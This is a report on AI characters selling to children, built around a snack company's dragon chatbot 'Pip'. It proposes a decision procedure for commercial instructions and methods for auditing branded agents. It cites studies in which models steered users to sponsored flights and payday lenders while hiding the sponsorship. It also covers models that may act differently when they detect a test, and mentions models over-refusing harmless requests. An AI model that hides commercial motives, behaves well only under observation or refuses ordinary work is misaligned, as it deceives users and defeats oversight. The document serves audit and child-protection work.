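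OpenAI gives two reasons for trusting operators this much, and neither holds for young children. It expects operators that restrict their users too heavily to lose out to competitors, but a 7-year-old can't see the operator's instructions to Pip, so she has no reason to switch to a more honest character. OpenAI also notes that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products, but she is too young to be allowed on ChatGPT.

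Some higher-ranking rules do help her. The model must comply with applicable law whatever the operator wants, and OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a root-level section, added in October 2025, that discourages language likely to make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model. So an operator can't properly instruct Pip to tell children it gets lonely without them.

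OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for users under 18: putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging support from people offline, treating teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and being transparent. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, but advertising isn't among the subjects listed. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI added that the model shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings when talking with teenagers.

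These principles describe how ChatGPT should treat people aged 13 to 17. They don't apply to Pip, because Pip isn't ChatGPT and its users are 6 to 10. OpenAI also has a policy of showing teenagers no ads in ChatGPT, which covers every subscription tier according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, but it doesn't apply to Pip either.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also gives operators more authority than users, but it protects users more firmly. Claude should treat an operator much as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, and follow unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Operators may give Claude a persona, limit its topics or have it withhold some information.

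Operators may not turn Claude against the people it is talking to. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and never manipulate users against their interests, for example by exploiting their emotions or inventing a deadline. These rules clearly exclude comforting a sad child with a sales pitch. It is less clear whether they exclude an announced advertisement, because buying one packet of snacks that a child enjoys isn't obviously against her interests.

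Anthropic lets operators build products for minors if they comply with children's privacy law, tell users they are dealing with an AI, and add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. These conditions focus on safety and AI disclosure rather than on selling.

Google relies more on its terms of use, which prohibit the use of Gemini in children's products and so rule out Pip. Some toymakers have ignored those terms, and a ban on the product doesn't cover how the model should treat a child who is already talking to it.

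OpenAI, at least, could fill this gap by adding a rule about selling to children. Its Model Spec already allows system rules that depend on a user's age and that no operator can override.

### Three policies for young users

Before a model receives any commercial instruction, the operator has to decide whether and how to sell to young users. The operator has three main options.

The first is to **disclose and sell**. Pip may promote snacks in the chat as long as a notice comes first. The best argument for this is that the company runs a legitimate business and needs money to run a free app and pay the people who moderate and test it. Children also like hearing about new things. A boy who collects toy dragons may be delighted to learn that a green one comes out on Friday, and it would be odd to call that a harm. Qiu and Mei similarly argue that adults can benefit when a system shows them products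 that suit them. A clearly announced advertisement might also teach the boy something about advertising.

This policy's weakness is that it depends on the notice, and notices have helped children recognise advertising much more than they have helped them resist it. It also depends on what the model writes during the conversation. BBB National Programs tells companies to review AI output thoroughly and to have evidence for any claim in it, but nobody can review Pip's replies before they reach the child. An operator that chooses this policy should write its advertisements in advance and have the app send them word for word.

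The second option is to **keep selling in a separate marked place**, such as a shop screen without Pip. The large assistants already do something like this for adults, and Microsoft also introduces Copilot's ads with what it calls an "ad voice", which explains how they relate to the conversation, according to Qiu and Mei. A separate shop lets the boy learn about the green dragon without exposing every other child to a pitch, and the company can still display its products. This arrangement is also easier to check, because any product Pip brings up unprompted is a fault.

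Even with a shop screen, the friendship still influences children. They may visit because they love Pip, and the company has an incentive to make the button large and have Pip mention the shop often. So the policy needs two more rules: Pip never points to the shop unless a child asks about products, and the shop never bases what it displays on what a child has told Pip.

The third option is **not to sell** to young users. Pip answers questions about the snacks but never promotes them, and the app has no shop for children. This policy works even if a child can't understand a notice, lies about her age or would do whatever the dragon asks. It is also the easiest to write into a system prompt. Anthropic has adopted a version of it for its own assistant, Claude. Qiu and Mei report the company's pledge that Claude won't show ads, let advertisers influence its answers or include third-party product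 placements nobody asked for.

The company loses money if Pip doesn't promote its snacks, and it might respond by charging parents or closing the app. BBB National Programs advises parents to consider ad-free or paid versions of apps, which is sensible for those who can afford them. But a snack company can absorb the loss more easily than most operators. An app with no other income may depend on advertising, whereas Pip makes children think well of the snack brand by being a good dragon, even without the line promoting its snacks.

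The best policy depends on age. The character shouldn't sell to children under 8, since most of them won't understand a disclosure. Selling in a separate place suits children from 8 to 12, who mostly know what a shop is for. Selling in the chat with a disclosure is defensible for teenagers if the product is harmless. Pip's app doesn't sort its users by age and some of them are 6, so the company shouldn't sell in the chat.

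### A decision procedure for the model

Some operators will choose poorly, so the model needs a procedure for handling whatever instructions it gets. The one below is this report's own synthesis of the evidence and rules described so far. It isn't any developer's policy, and it is stricter than OpenAI's published rules on honesty.

1. **How old is the user likely to be?** The model starts from the audience that the operator describes and lowers its estimate if the child gives an age or sounds younger. It doesn't raise the estimate just because a child writes well. If the evidence fits a range of ages, the model uses the youngest plausible one.
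2. **Does the instruction ask for advertising?** That means promoting a product or building liking for a brand, as judged by the earlier test for a single line. If it doesn't, the model skips questions 4 and 5 but still asks question 3.
3. **Does it need concealment or emotional pressure?** It does if it would stop working once the child knew about it, or if it relies on sadness, fear, guilt or loyalty to the character. The model drops that part. If nothing useful remains, it declines.
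4. **Could the product harm this user?** Allergies, age limits and health problems all count. So does a law or code against advertising the product to someone this age. If the answer is yes, the model doesn't promote the product, but it still answers questions about safety.
5. **Would this user understand the disclosure?** The model should assume not, unless the operator has tested the notice with children of this age and they passed. If they would understand it, the promotion may go ahead after the notice. Otherwise the model leaves the promotion out and talks about the product only when the child asks.

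The model can follow the instruction, follow it with disclosure, follow it in part, or decline it and keep helping the child. It should consider disclosure last because disclosure can't fix the earlier problems. Telling a child that something is an advertisement doesn't make a nut bar safe for a child with a nut allergy, or make it kind to sell to a child who is crying.

"Follow with disclosure" requires support from the app, because a notice works best in a voice other than Pip's and the model can only speak as Pip. The operator can give the model a tool (a program it can call during a chat) that plays the notice and then shows the company's prewritten message. Without such a tool, the model should treat the answer to question 5 as no.

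When the model declines to follow a commercial instruction, it usually shouldn't tell the child. A 7-year-old who has just lost a football match doesn't need to know that Pip was supposed to sell her something and didn't. Under the Model Spec, too, a model typically just ignores an instruction that a higher-ranking rule has overruled. But if she asks about it, Pip has to answer honestly.

The model should also apply the procedure to an instruction's purpose, not just its wording. "Remind children how much Pip loves crunchy things" names no product, but its purpose is fairly obvious in a snack company's prompt. Pip also shouldn't get around a refusal by handing the pitch to a second character. Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec similarly forbids models from evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

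### Six instructions to Pip

Suppose the snack company puts six instructions in Pip's system prompt. The app is for children aged 6 to 10, and the model doesn't know which child it is talking to. No disclosure notice has passed a test with the youngest children.

| Instruction | Outcome | Pip's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay with stories about Pip's world." | Follow | To a boy who wants help with fractions: "I only do dragon stories here, so try a teacher or a grown-up for fractions. Shall I tell you about the egg I lost?" |
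| "Mention our new chilli snack." | Follow in part | To a girl who asks whether there are any new snacks: "Yes, a chilli one. It's spicy. The company that made me sells it." |
| "When a child is sad, mention the new snack." | Decline and keep helping | To a girl whose friend ignored her all day: "Oh no, that's a horrid feeling. Do you want to tell me what happened? You could tell someone at home, too." |
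| "Tell the child to ask a parent to buy it." | Decline and keep helping | To a boy who says he wants the snack: "That's for you and your grown-ups to decide. It's fine if you don't get it." |
| "If anyone asks, say you're not an advert." | Decline and keep helping | To a girl who asks whether Pip is an advert: "Partly, yes. A snack company made me. It hopes that if you like me, you'll like its snacks." |
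| "Don't compare our snacks with other food." | Follow in part | To a boy who asks whether another company's crisps are better: "I'm not a fair judge, because the company that made me sells snacks. Try both packets' labels with a grown-up." |

**Brand stories.** An operator may limit what its character talks about. The Model Spec has a similar case, in which a recipe app's assistant turns down a request for sports news and offers a recipe. The limit doesn't apply when a child is in trouble. If a girl writes that someone at home is hurting her, Pip stops the story, tells her that it isn't her fault and helps her reach an adult or a helpline. The stories also must not be advertisements. A story in which Pip gets its fire back by eating the company's snacks is an advertisement, and it suggests to a 6-year-old that the snacks do something they don't. Pip can tell the same story with a magic pepper.

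The instruction about the new snack is plainly advertising, requires no concealment and, for most children, promotes something fairly harmless. It fails only at question 5, because the user might be 6. If the app knew that a girl was 9, and children her age had passed the test, the tool could play the short spoken notice and then show the company's message. Pip would keep talking about dragons and mention the snack only if she asked. In Britain, a snack high in salt would already have failed at question 4.

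This instruction has Pip advertise to a child when she is sad, which is when she is least able to think about why Pip is saying it. The company might say, perhaps sincerely, that it only wants to cheer children up, but plenty of things cheer up a sad child, and the instruction has Pip suggest the one that the company sells. OpenAI's example of a good reply to a lonely user is warm, offers to listen and avoids claiming a special bond. Pip's reply does the same, and also points the girl towards people who can hug her.

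**Asking a parent.** This applies emotional pressure through the parent, and several countries ban it in advertising. The instruction makes Pip start promoting the snack, whereas Pip's reply mentions grown-ups only after a boy has said he wants it, and leaves the decision to his family. Pip should also say that it's fine to go without, because a child may hear "ask your grown-ups" as a job from the dragon.

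**Denying being an advertisement.** Pip can keep up some pretences. The Model Spec recommends a gently evasive answer when someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, in case a small child is listening, and Pip may be just as evasive about where dragons sleep. A child who plays along with a dragon has more or less agreed to that pretence, but not to a false answer about who made Pip and why. The company may still keep the exact wording of its prompt private, since Pip can decline to recite its instructions without lying about their purpose.

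**Comparisons.** Acme's chatbot shows that an operator can reasonably refuse to advertise its rivals. Pip therefore needn't rank brands of crisps, as long as it explains why and doesn't disparage the others. But it can't refuse a comparison for that reason when the answer affects a child's health. If a boy asks whether the snack is as good for him as an apple, Pip should tell him the apple is better for him, because avoiding the question would leave him thinking the two are about equal.

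A child may also ask, "Do you want me to buy it?" Pip could reply, "The company that made me does. I'm a computer program, so it makes no difference to me. You can say no and we'll keep talking." This reply separates the dragon from the company, a distinction young children may not make without help. A plain "no" would hide what the company wants, while a child who is fond of Pip might respond to a plain "yes" by buying the snack to please it.

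### The same instructions at 15

Suppose the company runs an older version of Pip in a messaging service, and the operator knows that a user is 15. Most 15-year-olds understand what an advertisement is for, so in this case the model may follow the instruction to mention the new snack, provided it discloses the advertising with a notice that has passed a test with teenagers. The message could read: "Ad. We've got a new chilli flavour. We run this chat, and we want you to buy it." If the user then asks whether it is any good, the model can answer, "I'm set up to be positive about it, so look for reviews from people who paid for it."

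That is more permissive than OpenAI's own rule for ChatGPT. The stricter rule makes sense for a general assistant, which teenagers consult about homework, health and their families. Someone who opens a chat with a snack brand has a better idea of what to expect. The older Pip still shouldn't call itself her friend, because OpenAI's rule for teenagers is a good one and because friendship makes the notice less effective.

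The instruction about sad users is no more acceptable when the user is 15, and following it may do more harm. Suppose the girl writes that she hates how she looks and has skipped lunch. Even if she understands advertising, praising a snack then would exploit her mood and be dangerous, since disordered eating is one of the subjects on which OpenAI wants extra care with teenagers. The model should leave out the snack and reply with something like: "I'm sorry today's been so bad. If you're skipping meals because of how you feel about your body, please tell someone you trust, like a parent or the school nurse. Do you want to talk about what set it off?"

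### Overcaution, wrong guesses and laxer models

The procedure stops Pip from bringing up a product first, but never from answering a child's question about one. It therefore shouldn't make the dragon timid or slightly preachy, as a company might complain. Models do sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a Pip that changed the subject whenever a child said "snack" would be annoying and dishonest.

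A related complaint is that the model would substitute its own judgement for the operator's. OpenAI's new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, and OpenAI applies the same approach to operators' instructions. A snack company is also entitled to know what it is paying for. The developer should therefore publish the rule as a term of service, so that the company learns before launch that its model won't pitch to sad children. Publishing the rule works less well for question 3, where the model has to judge what counts as emotional pressure. Companies and developers will disagree about some cases, and the developer should publish examples of those too.

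The model will also misjudge some users' ages. If it takes a 15-year-old for a 9-year-old, she misses an advertisement and may find the conversation babyish, which is a minor loss. Taking a 9-year-old for a 15-year-old is worse. Most of the procedure still protects him, because questions 3 and 4 catch concealment, pressure and most dangerous products at any age. Of the six instructions to Pip, only the one about mentioning the new snack has a different outcome when the user is 15. The misjudged boy would see one announced advertisement that he may not understand, but the model wouldn't lie to him about it or pitch to him when he was upset.

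When OpenAI isn't confident about a ChatGPT user's age, it gives them the under-18 version. An operator can do the same, but it also needs a version for younger children, because OpenAI's starts at 13 and a 9-year-old needs more protection than it was designed to give.

The hardest problem is that an operator can leave. If one developer's model won't tell children to pester their parents, the snack company can move Pip to another developer's model, or download an open-weight model and run it without a developer monitoring it. The strict developer would then lose a customer without protecting anyone. But operators have had little reason to switch so far, since all five models in the book-buying experiment sold hard when instructed to. Switching also takes work, and a well-known food company might not want the press to report that it sought out a model that would lie to 7-year-olds.

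Small, little-known toymakers have less to fear from newspapers, so the objection is mostly right for them. Developers could reduce the problem by adopting similar rules for minors, though that wouldn't affect models that anyone can download. Only a duty on the operator would apply no matter which model Pip runs on.

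## Auditing a branded agent

A duty on operators is useful only if someone can check whether they meet it. The snack company may give Pip careless instructions that nobody outside the company reads, and the model may not follow even careful ones. An auditor has to find out what Pip says to children and how much of it comes from the company's commercial instructions.

### The nearest existing measurement

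The closest published test involves imaginary adults buying flights. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as travel-booking assistants, with a system prompt containing a suggestion, rather than an order, to favour certain sponsoring airlines. A model could therefore still put the customer first. It chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a bias towards a famous airline wouldn't distort the results.

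Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In another experiment, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline, and the researchers checked whether models that brought up the sponsored flight disclosed the sponsorship. They also tested two other kinds of sponsor: study services when a user asked for help with a maths problem, and payday lenders, which offer short, very expensive loans, when a user described money troubles.

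| What the model did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 28% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight and left out the sponsorship | about 37% of such replies | 89% | 98% |
| Solved the maths problem, then plugged a study service | 47% | 0% | 25% |
| Suggested a payday lender | at least 60% | 71% | 0 to 1% |

No single score would rank these models fairly. Of the three, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the expensive flight least often, but it was also the least likely to disclose that a flight was sponsored. Its 98% non-disclosure rate is a little less bad than it sounds, because it never hid the price and almost never praised the sponsored flight above the other. The maths result is the closest to how a child would use a chatbot. The prompt asked for promotion only when the user needed it, and users don't need it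 when the model has just solved their problem.

An auditor who reads "always put the child first" in Pip's system prompt still has to test Pip, because such an instruction is weak evidence of how an agent will behave. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, it usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in some conditions over 90% of the time.

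*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT or Gemini steers anyone. That is right about the live products, which run on other prompts. But the models behaved very differently under the same instruction, so an audit has to cover the model as well as the prompt.

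Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of them open-weight. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials and a payday lender in 96%. For an auditor, the most useful part is their account of three faults in their own first attempt, none of which produced an error message:

- The automated judge, a language model that labels the replies, had too small a limit on its output. It used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software labelled every reply "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%.
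- Some models put their answers in a different data field from the one the software read, so it stored blank replies.
- The judge could see the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the prompt, and took this as disclosure to the customer. The concealment rate came out at 3%, where the original results suggested about 96%.

An operator hoping for good news could have published that 3% in good faith. Before trusting any result, an auditor should run the whole pipeline on a few conversations with known answers, including one in which Pip is clearly trying to sell something without disclosing it.

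One of the replication's comparisons also looks doubtful. Maier and colleagues treat a regression value of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 as a close match for the original 0.86. But their value is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, while the original values appear to be probabilities, since they all lie between 0 and 1.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in both papers. The newest model in the replication, Qwen3.6 from April 2026, recommended the sponsored flight 73% of the time. *Advising or Convincing* (2026) covers more recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but tests opinions rather than products. When a reply pushed against the user's leaning, five of the six models, all but Claude Sonnet 5, hid that they had a view in 89 to 100% of cases. This gives little reason to expect newer models to name a sponsor unprompted, though only a test with a sponsor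 can show whether they do.

### What child-safety benchmarks leave out

An auditor can learn very little about a character's selling from its score on a child-safety benchmark, a standard set of test conversations with scoring rules. An operator may still offer a good score as evidence that the character is safe.

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests or handles distress well. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) adapts 200 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, violence and dangerous pranks for users aged 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and grades how firmly models refuse. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 500 prompts about twelve risks, including grooming, emotional dependency and scams. In the scam prompts, the scammer is a user who wants the model's help, not the company that runs the model.

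In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) collected the category definitions of 17 safety frameworks, seven of them about children, and found that none covered a child who reveals abuse. The seven children's frameworks also have no category for a chatbot that promotes its own operator's products.

KORA, a public benchmark of 26 risks to children, is the closest available test for branded agents. One of its risks covers both dangerous viral challenges and "commercial exploitation", meaning gambling, loot boxes (paid game items with random contents) and high-pressure spending tactics. A branded dragon character that says snacks taste good when you're worn out would probably pass, because the remark isn't high-pressure. KORA also covers parasocial attachment, so it could flag an agent that calls itself the child's friend, regardless of commercial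 motive.

KORA's team has tested live products for the same risks. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 simulated conversations with 11 apps failed. Each app had only four conversations per risk, according to KORA's methodology. An app that fails half of its conversations on commercial exploitation would still have about a one-in-sixteen chance of passing all four.

*Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026), a paper on detecting advertisements aimed at children, notes that computational work on minors has focused on harmful content rather than commercial content. An auditor of Pip can borrow the benchmarks' methods but will have to write new scenarios.

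### Documents before conversations

The auditor should start by asking the operator for everything that reaches the model: the current system prompt and its earlier versions, any scripts, the documents the app looks up, and what it saves about each child. The current prompt should be exactly the one in use, because a single sentence can change what the model discloses. In *RealityTest* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in close to 90% of conversations when it had no special instructions, and in under 5% when given one sentence telling it not to.

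The auditor also needs the operator's contracts with sponsors and licensors. The question of whether anyone had paid for the doll Cayla's lines about Disney was left open, and a contract promising a partner a certain number of mentions would quickly settle it.

The third request is for success measures, the figures that the company's staff watch and try to raise. These can reveal selling that does not appear in the prompt. Suppose the snack company writes twenty versions of Pip's personality, tries each on a few thousand families, and keeps the version that leads to the most snack purchases. The winning prompt may not mention snacks. In that case, the auditor could not compare Pip's behavior with and without a commercial instruction. Only the trial records would show that the company chose Pip's personality because it sold the most snacks.

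### Paired conversations

After getting the documents, the auditor runs the same scenarios with and without the commercial instructions. The scenarios should include the situations where Pip's rules matter most, such as when a child is sad, asks whether Pip is an advert, has a nut allergy or prefers another company's crisps. Many should be ordinary talk about dragons and school, because most real conversations will be.

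Paired conversations diverge as soon as Pip's replies differ. The auditor can send identical messages from the child in both, which keeps the comparison controlled but soon sounds odd, as when the child says "Yes please!" to an offer Pip never made. Letting the simulated child respond freely is more natural but adds random variation. Fixed messages are better for short tests and free responses for long ones. In some runs the auditor should also replace the snack's name with an invented one, for the same reason Wu and colleagues picked airlines at random.

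The runs without commercial instructions also show how often the judge raises false alarms. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for traces of a hidden instruction in models' reasoning. Every case in its main data contained an instruction, so that data could not show how often the detector would flag a case without one. The paper therefore added 1,520 runs with nothing hidden. If a judge finds covert selling in 3% of chats where Pip has nothing to sell, a 3% rate for the live Pip is not evidence of covert selling.

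An auditor needs many conversations to detect a small effect. With 300 in each group, the auditor can reliably detect a rise in product mentions from 3% to about 8%, but would miss a rise from 3% to 5% about three times in four.

### Whether simulated children can stand in for real ones

Auditors have a language model play the child, because it would be wrong to have hundreds of real children try to provoke a character into manipulating them. For Pip the dragon, they would simulate children aged 6, 8 and 10. The children's backgrounds should vary too, because models in the flight experiment recommended the expensive option to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Pip might likewise talk more about snacks to a child who mentions having a lot of pocket money.

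Simulated children should not usually announce their age. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, asked 13 models the kinds of questions that children of 7 to 11 ask, and had a judge score the answers from 1 to 5. Compared with the bare question, hints that a child was asking raised the average score by 0.89 points, and a system prompt stating the age range raised it by 1.67. Stating the age every time would therefore make a character with a mixed audience look safer than it is. The difference should be smaller for Pip, whose prompt already describes the audience.

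The conversations also need to be long. Arif and colleagues found that quality could drop by nearly a full point as a simulated child kept asking. In *RealityTest*, 20 turns of earlier conversation made the same model disclose more often in some scenarios and less often in others, and the researchers could not predict the direction from the model alone. Some tests of Pip should run for 20 turns or more, and some should bring the same simulated child back the next day with the app's memory on.

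It is uncertain how closely these simulations resemble children, as their makers mostly acknowledge. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) built simulated users in four age bands from 6 to 17 by adjusting vocabulary, length and randomness. They claim only that the results are plausible. A statistical test found no significant difference from recorded children's speech, but this is weaker evidence than showing a match, and children may not type to a branded character the way they speak. KORA's team also says that it can't be sure its simulated child talks like a real one, and that short chats don't capture a bond that builds over weeks.

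Still, simulations have found useful differences. The four models that Murali and colleagues tested averaged 0.715 out of 1 with the youngest simulated users and 0.797 with those aged 9 to 11. The average for the youngest group was about 10% lower; the paper's figure of 11.5% comes from dividing the difference by the lower score.

Testing with a simulated child can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because it covers only the kinds of message the auditor thought of. If Pip pitches snacks to a plausible simulated 7-year-old who has lost a football match, the company should fix the problem, even if no real child would have used exactly those words. The simulation also can't show how Pip affects children, because a simulated child doesn't get hungry or grow fond of Pip. The comprehension test with real children is needed to find out whether they understand a disclosure.

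Auditors can improve the simulations by having people who work with children review them. For *CAREBench*, a clinical psychologist rated 73% of the reviewed prompts as very realistic, and the researchers revised the ones the psychologist flagged.

### Checking the automated judge

Few auditors can afford to have people read thousands of long conversations, so they usually have a language model label them. Maier and colleagues had three models label the same 1,000 replies. One labeled 47% of them as containing sponsored recommendations, another 65% and the third 71%. For concealed sponsorship, two models gave rates of about a third, and the other gave a rate of 5%.

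How much the judges agreed depended on the question. Maier and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.78 or higher for every pair of judges on whether the sponsored flight came up, but ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 on whether the reply hid the sponsorship. An auditor should therefore ask narrow questions, such as "Did Pip name one of the company's products before the child did?", rather than whether Pip was manipulative.

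Judges that compare two conversations can also be affected by the order in which they see them. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models which of two replies had the better-placed advertisement. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the replies. A much smaller model trained on human judgements did better than all eight, and training one may be worth the cost for an operator that audits often.

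People have to check a sample of the judge's labels, though people also disagree with each other. In *CAREBench*, two parents who rated the same reply as acceptable or unacceptable agreed 78% of the time. Two readers should label each sampled conversation separately, without seeing the judge's label, and a third should settle any differences.

This sample gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity, the share of clean conversations that it passes. The auditor can then correct the observed failure rate:

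true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 6% of Pip's conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the corrected failure rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 3.4%. In 1,000 conversations, that means about 34 real failures, and the judge catches about 31 of them. It also flags about 29 clean conversations, so nearly half of its 60 flags are false.

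The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample used to estimate the 97%. If that sample had 200 clean conversations and six false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. At 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 5.6%, and at 6% it would be zero.

Having people read every conversation that the judge flags is safer, because it removes the false alarms. The misses are harder to find. In this example, the judge wrongly passed three or four conversations out of 940, and a random sample of 100 of those 940 would include none of them about two times in three. The auditor can instead instruct a copy of Pip to sell covertly, have people confirm which conversations contain failures, and count how many the judge catches. Failures produced on instruction are probably more obvious than natural ones, so this test will tend to overstate the share of failures that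 the judge catches.

### How many clean conversations are enough

If Pip completes 300 independent conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 conversations in a row without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is close to 1%. When no conversation fails, an auditor can approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of conversations.

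A failure rate of 1% over 100,000 conversations is 1,000 failures. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 test conversations without a failure, and that limit would still allow 100 failures over 100,000 conversations.

These figures assume that the conversations are independent, but a scenario that goes well once will probably go well again. If the auditor runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and runs of the same scenario have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 conversations carry roughly as much information as 77 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.1), and the limit rises to nearly 4%. Adding new scenarios therefore provides more information than repeating the same ones.

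A company can also pass by repeating the audit until the agent succeeds. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a run of 300 tests without a failure, so over 14 runs it has roughly an even chance of doing so at least once. The auditor should fix the number of runs in advance and report them all.

An audit should tolerate some failures less than others. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the organisation doesn't average its scores, because strength in one area would then offset a life-threatening failure in another. It also treats a given failure rate as more serious in a product that millions use. It currently requires a success rate of at least 95% for detecting a clear disclosure of a crisis.

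The same approach works for selling snacks, although lives are rarely at stake. The company should hold back the release after one confirmed case in which Pip denies being an advertisement, pitches to an upset child or recommends nuts to a child with an allergy. It can set a maximum rate for unprompted product mentions to cheerful children, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

### Reading real conversations

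Simulations show how Pip behaves in a situation, but only real logs can show how often that situation arises. Suppose Pip fails in 10% of tests with a sad child and 0.1% of other tests. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.6% if 5% of real conversations involve a sad child, but close to 0.1% if hardly any do.

Children tell Pip things they would not tell a stranger, so the auditor should read as little as possible. The operator can draw a random sample, remove names, schools and addresses, and have the auditor work on the operator's systems so that no conversation leaves the company. The auditor should take away only counts and labels. Parents should know in advance that these checks happen, and where the law requires parental consent, that consent should cover the checks. Removing names does not fully protect children, because a child's story about her family can still identify her.

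The auditor will probably also come across a child who is being hurt. Egal and Taskin note that children tend to reveal abuse indirectly, while talking about other things. They tried five invented disclosures on six popular chatbots, and none of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that child-interviewing specialists recommend. The auditor needs a child-protection specialist on call and an agreed plan before anyone opens the logs. The plan can't simply be to tell the parents, since a parent may be causing the harm.

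### Reporting and retesting

An audit report should let another team repeat the work. Maier and colleagues' three faults came from details that the original paper did not describe, so the report should include the judge's instructions and settings, the exact model version, the scenarios and, for simulated conversations, the full transcripts. It should also state the denominator of each percentage. For example, GPT-5.1's 89% rate of leaving out the sponsorship is based only on replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

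The auditor can report that Pip promoted snacks without a notice in 3% of conversations, but a lawyer or regulator has to decide what the legal consequences are. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* makes a similar point about classifiers, that labeling advertising accurately is not the same as detecting a breach of the law.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the prompt, the memory, the product documents or the model. The developer may also change the model without changing its name. In Maier and colleagues' trials, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight only 45% of the time, well below what the original results implied, and they suspect that OpenAI had updated the model since then. Running a short set of scenarios every week would catch such a change. The company should also recheck the judge, because an operator's wording will change. *Generative Engine Optimization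 Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) similarly recommends recalibrating commercial-disclosure labels in AI search as marketers' tactics change.

Some scenarios should stay secret from the operator. Common Sense Media warns that a company can improve its score on a benchmark without removing the underlying harm. A marketing team that knew all 300 scenarios could easily write a prompt that makes the agent behave well only in those.

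### Agents that behave differently under test

A clean audit could also mean Pip behaved well only because somebody was checking. The model itself may detect a test. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5's willingness to accept a secret advantage in a bluffing game varied with what the researchers told it about being observed. Simulated children can reveal a test if their spelling is too accurate, or if they have all just lost a football match.

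A simple way for the operator to cheat is to give the auditor's accounts a less promotional prompt than children's accounts get. The auditor should therefore run some tests from ordinary phones, with new accounts, without telling the company when.

Comparing the tests with real logs is the best check on both problems. Suppose Pip brings up snacks unprompted in 2% of real conversations but in none of 300 tests. If the true rate were 2% in both, 300 tests with no mention of snacks would happen only about once in 430 attempts. That doesn't prove cheating, because real children may talk about food more than simulated ones do. To find out, the auditor can replay the children's side of the logged conversations, with names removed, in the test setup. If Pip promoted snacks to the real children but doesn't in the replay, the operator needs to explain the difference.

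### Who should do the audit

The people who can see the most of Pip have the most to lose from a bad result.

| Auditor | What it can see | Main reason for doubt | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything | It profits from the selling | Tests before every change |
| Developer | The model and, if its terms allow, the prompts | The operator is its customer | Looking for the same abuse across many operators |
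| Industry body, such as CARU | What the company volunteers | The industry set it up | Review before launch |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It usually arrives after the harm | Cases where a company refuses access |
| Outside assessor | The public app, and anything the company shares | It rarely sees the prompt, and may need industry money | Unannounced tests of the live app |

Operators should test their own characters anyway, because nobody else can do it before every change. But KORA's team notes that while AI labs have red teams, staff who attack a product to find its faults, most companies that build products on the labs' models don't. A snack company could still use open test software to simulate the children and add its own commercial scenarios.

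Outside assessors are more independent but don't have the most important document. KORA examines an app's sign-up, settings and policies through a child's account and compares them with an adult's. Its team found that these parts of an app often looked safer than its conversations were. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, also used accounts for minors and adults. It sorted advertising into formal advertisements with the platform's label, videos that their creators had marked as paid promotion, and undisclosed promotion that a model identified from signs such as discount codes. An assessor could sort Pip's remarks in much the same way.

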